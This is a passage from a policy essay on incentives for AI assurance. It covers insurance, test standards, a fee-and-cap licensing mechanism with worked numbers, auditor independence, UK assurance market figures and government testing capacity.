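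Partnership on AI also points out that insurance mainly addresses legal liability. An insurer has little reason to ask for evidence about harms nobody could sue over. The evidence insurers ask for therefore depends largely on the liability rule, which drafters often leave vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on one blueprint for frontier AI, calls liability for severe harm the backstop that would give the other duties consequences, but notes that the blueprint states it only as a principle.

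This leaves open which tests insurers of AI agents now require and which losses they exclude. The wording of the policies matters more than how many companies buy them. An insurer that asks only for a SOC 2 certificate learns about a company's data security but not whether its agent sends customers the right refund. A policy that excluded every action no person had approved would not cover the riskiest use of agents, but the company could still advertise that it was insured.

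### Published test standards

A standard that specifies in advance what evidence is enough makes compliance cheaper and more predictable, so fewer firms gain by leaving. The FDA approved devices faster once it had published guidelines for their type. British companies seem to need similar help with AI. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing rules.

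For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 assurance professionals and other experts. Some wanted the consistency of standards, while others said that standards in practice narrow what an assessor looks at, which is a serious drawback when the dangerous failure is one that nobody listed. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, suggests standardising how assessors carry out an evaluation instead of the test itself, because a fixed test soon becomes obsolete. That leaves more to the assessor's judgement, which makes the result less predictable for the supplier. According to Pratt, formal international standards for AI agents are still at the planning stage, while companies already use the agents.

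### A licence that unsafe developers wouldn't want

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licence that unsafe developers would choose not to apply for, even if the regulator can't inspect their models. A developer pays an entry fee, and test results then determine how much the licence allows it to earn, up to a cap. The regulator sets the terms so that only developers who meet the safety requirement can expect to recover the fee.

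Suppose the fee is 15 and the cap is 250, as in one of the paper's experiments, and systems must have a failure rate below 5%. The regulator tests the system on 55 randomly chosen cases. The developer may earn up to 250 if the system handles all of them correctly, and nothing if it fails even one.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Expected earnings | Expected profit after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
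| 1% | 57.5% | 143.8 | 128.8 |
| 4% | 10.6% | 26.5 | 11.5 |
| 5% | 6.0% | 14.9 | −0.1 |
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.8 | −14.2 |

Unsafe developers stay away because they lose money on average. For this to hold, an unsafe system must have at most a C/R probability of passing the test, here 15/250 or 6%. The test can fail some safe systems, because a safe developer with a modest chance of passing still expects a profit. A real developer might not accept a 42% chance of earning nothing from a good product, but more test cases and a less abrupt rule would reduce that risk.

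The mechanism assumes that developers know how safe their systems are and act on expected profit. But stent manufacturers were about as uncertain as doctors until their trials ended. An overconfident developer would apply with an unsafe system and might pass by luck.

It also assumes that developers without a licence stay out of the market, though Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their licence does not physically prevent deployment. If a developer could earn 20 by selling without a licence, perhaps from abroad or under a different product description, every unsafe developer in the table would do so. So would the safe developer with a 4% failure rate, since the licence offers it only 11.5. The licence would then cause leakage among safe developers too, which a regulator could prevent only by policing unlicensed sales.

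The paper's main theorem says that such a licence can enforce a requirement only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant (mathematically, the non-compliant set must be closed and convex). Many checklists fail this condition. Suppose a diagnostic tool must be more than 85% accurate for both men and women. One model scores 95% for men and 80% for women, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A supplier that assigns each patient to one of the two models with equal probability scores 87.5% for both groups and passes without improving either model.

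A regulator could instead set a minimum for average accuracy across the groups, which satisfies the theorem. But with equal weights, the first model would pass on its own with an average of 87.5%, despite its poor results for women. The regulator has to choose between a rule that suppliers can game and one that measures something slightly different from what it wanted.

### Limited approval followed by monitoring

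A supplier that can start with a few customers, under observation, loses less while waiting for full approval, so it has less reason to launch elsewhere. Regulators also see how the product performs in real use, which laboratory tests predict poorly.

In one version of Singh and colleagues' licence, permitted earnings could start at the fee of 15, rise by 2.5% after each case the system handles correctly, and fall by 47.5% after each failure. For a system that fails in 5% of cases, the rises and falls cancel out on average, so its developer can't expect to gain. After 100 cases, the developer could earn about 91 if the system had failed once, but only about 6, less than the fee, if it had failed five times.

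This requires someone to record each outcome, which apparently nobody did systematically for new stents in Europe. AI suppliers don't seem to keep such records voluntarily, since Pratt reports that customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other assurance service. A regulator that grants limited approval without requiring these records is only approving the product on less evidence.

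Withdrawing a limited approval can be hard once customers depend on the product. A fixed term would help, because the approval would end unless the supplier produced the evidence.

### Buyers that ask for evidence

A large buyer can require the same evidence from every supplier, including those abroad or outside a regulator's authority. A supplier can't avoid the requirement by moving, because it is part of the contract. The spread of SOC 2 among agent developers suggests that such requirements work, but buyers get only the evidence they ask for.

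Buyers currently ask for little outside assurance of AI. DSIT counted 524 companies supplying AI assurance in Britain in 2024, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services). The government's 2025 roadmap still used the count of 524. Only 84 of the companies specialised in AI assurance:

| Type of company | Number |
|---|---|
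| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms | 182 |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies with in-house assurance of the AI they use | 33 |

Much of the market therefore consists of companies that also build AI, so the total is a poor measure of independent checking. Britain also had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance at the time. An earlier government study found 17 specialists in 2023, which suggests fast growth, although the two studies may have counted differently. DSIT projects a market of £6.53 billion by 2035 if growth continues at the pace of the previous five years. The department wants to promote the industry, and its forecast depends on demand that has been slow to appear.

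Pratt gives four reasons for weak demand for AI assurance: regulators' expectations are unclear, companies know little about what independent assurance offers, they fear exposing proprietary systems, and they don't understand the risks of newer AI. Only the fear of exposure is about a drawback of assurance itself. Better information could address the other three without making checks more expensive, so demand might grow without pushing business to less scrutinized actors.

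At a workshop Pratt helped run in Glasgow, 46% of 76 respondents considered legislation one of the most promising ways to raise demand for assurance, and 41% chose registers of AI uses and incident reports. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for assured systems. Many participants work in assurance and would gain customers if the law required it, so the poll is better evidence of what the industry wants than of what would work.

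Consumers are unlikely to supply the missing scrutiny. In DSIT's focus groups, people judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks, and wanted details only for high-risk uses. A quality mark can therefore influence them even if the test behind it is poor.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor whose client can dismiss it has a reason to be lenient. Groves and colleagues distinguish assessors under contract to the company they assess from reviewers with no such contract, whom a government might appoint. People often call both kinds "independent".

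In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly selected some plants for a new system, in which auditors were assigned to plants, paid from a central fund and checked through repeat measurements. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less.

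The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who pays. Pollution is also easier to check than the safety of an AI model, because a second person can measure the same chimney, while two competent assessors may disagree about whether a model is safe. That probably makes the conflict of interest worse for AI, because a lenient verdict is harder to expose.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, very large developers would hire their own verifiers, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill tries to limit it by having the government license the verifiers, who could see unredacted records at any time and could not misrepresent their findings. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, and Congress's audit office would review their independence from the industry every year. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, supports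 a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real outcomes. But if developers choose their verifiers, verifiers may compete by being easy to satisfy. Assigning them at random from the licensed list and paying them from a common fund would keep the private market and remove much of that temptation.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A short deadline favours audit firms that developers already know.

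### Testing at public expense

If the government pays for tests, a supplier saves less by avoiding them. Public funding also suits verification because rivals share its benefits. But taxpayers may end up subsidising checks for some of the world's richest companies. A fee on large developers could fund the tests without giving them control over the testers.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It warns that a requirement to test before release would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing. If five developers each released four models a year and CAISI could test ten, the backlog would grow by ten models a year. Officials would then have to delay releases or approve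 models without full testing, and developers could keep using the waiting models internally unless the rule also covered internal use. Long waits at Europe's notified bodies and the halving of the Pentagon's testing office show that both delays and incomplete testing are plausible.

Politics can influence a government tester even if developers can't, and after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, developers may be reluctant to show officials their models' weaknesses. FRONTIER's emergency orders include some protection against political influence. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the commerce secretary made a fresh finding, and at a hearing the secretary would have to justify the order.
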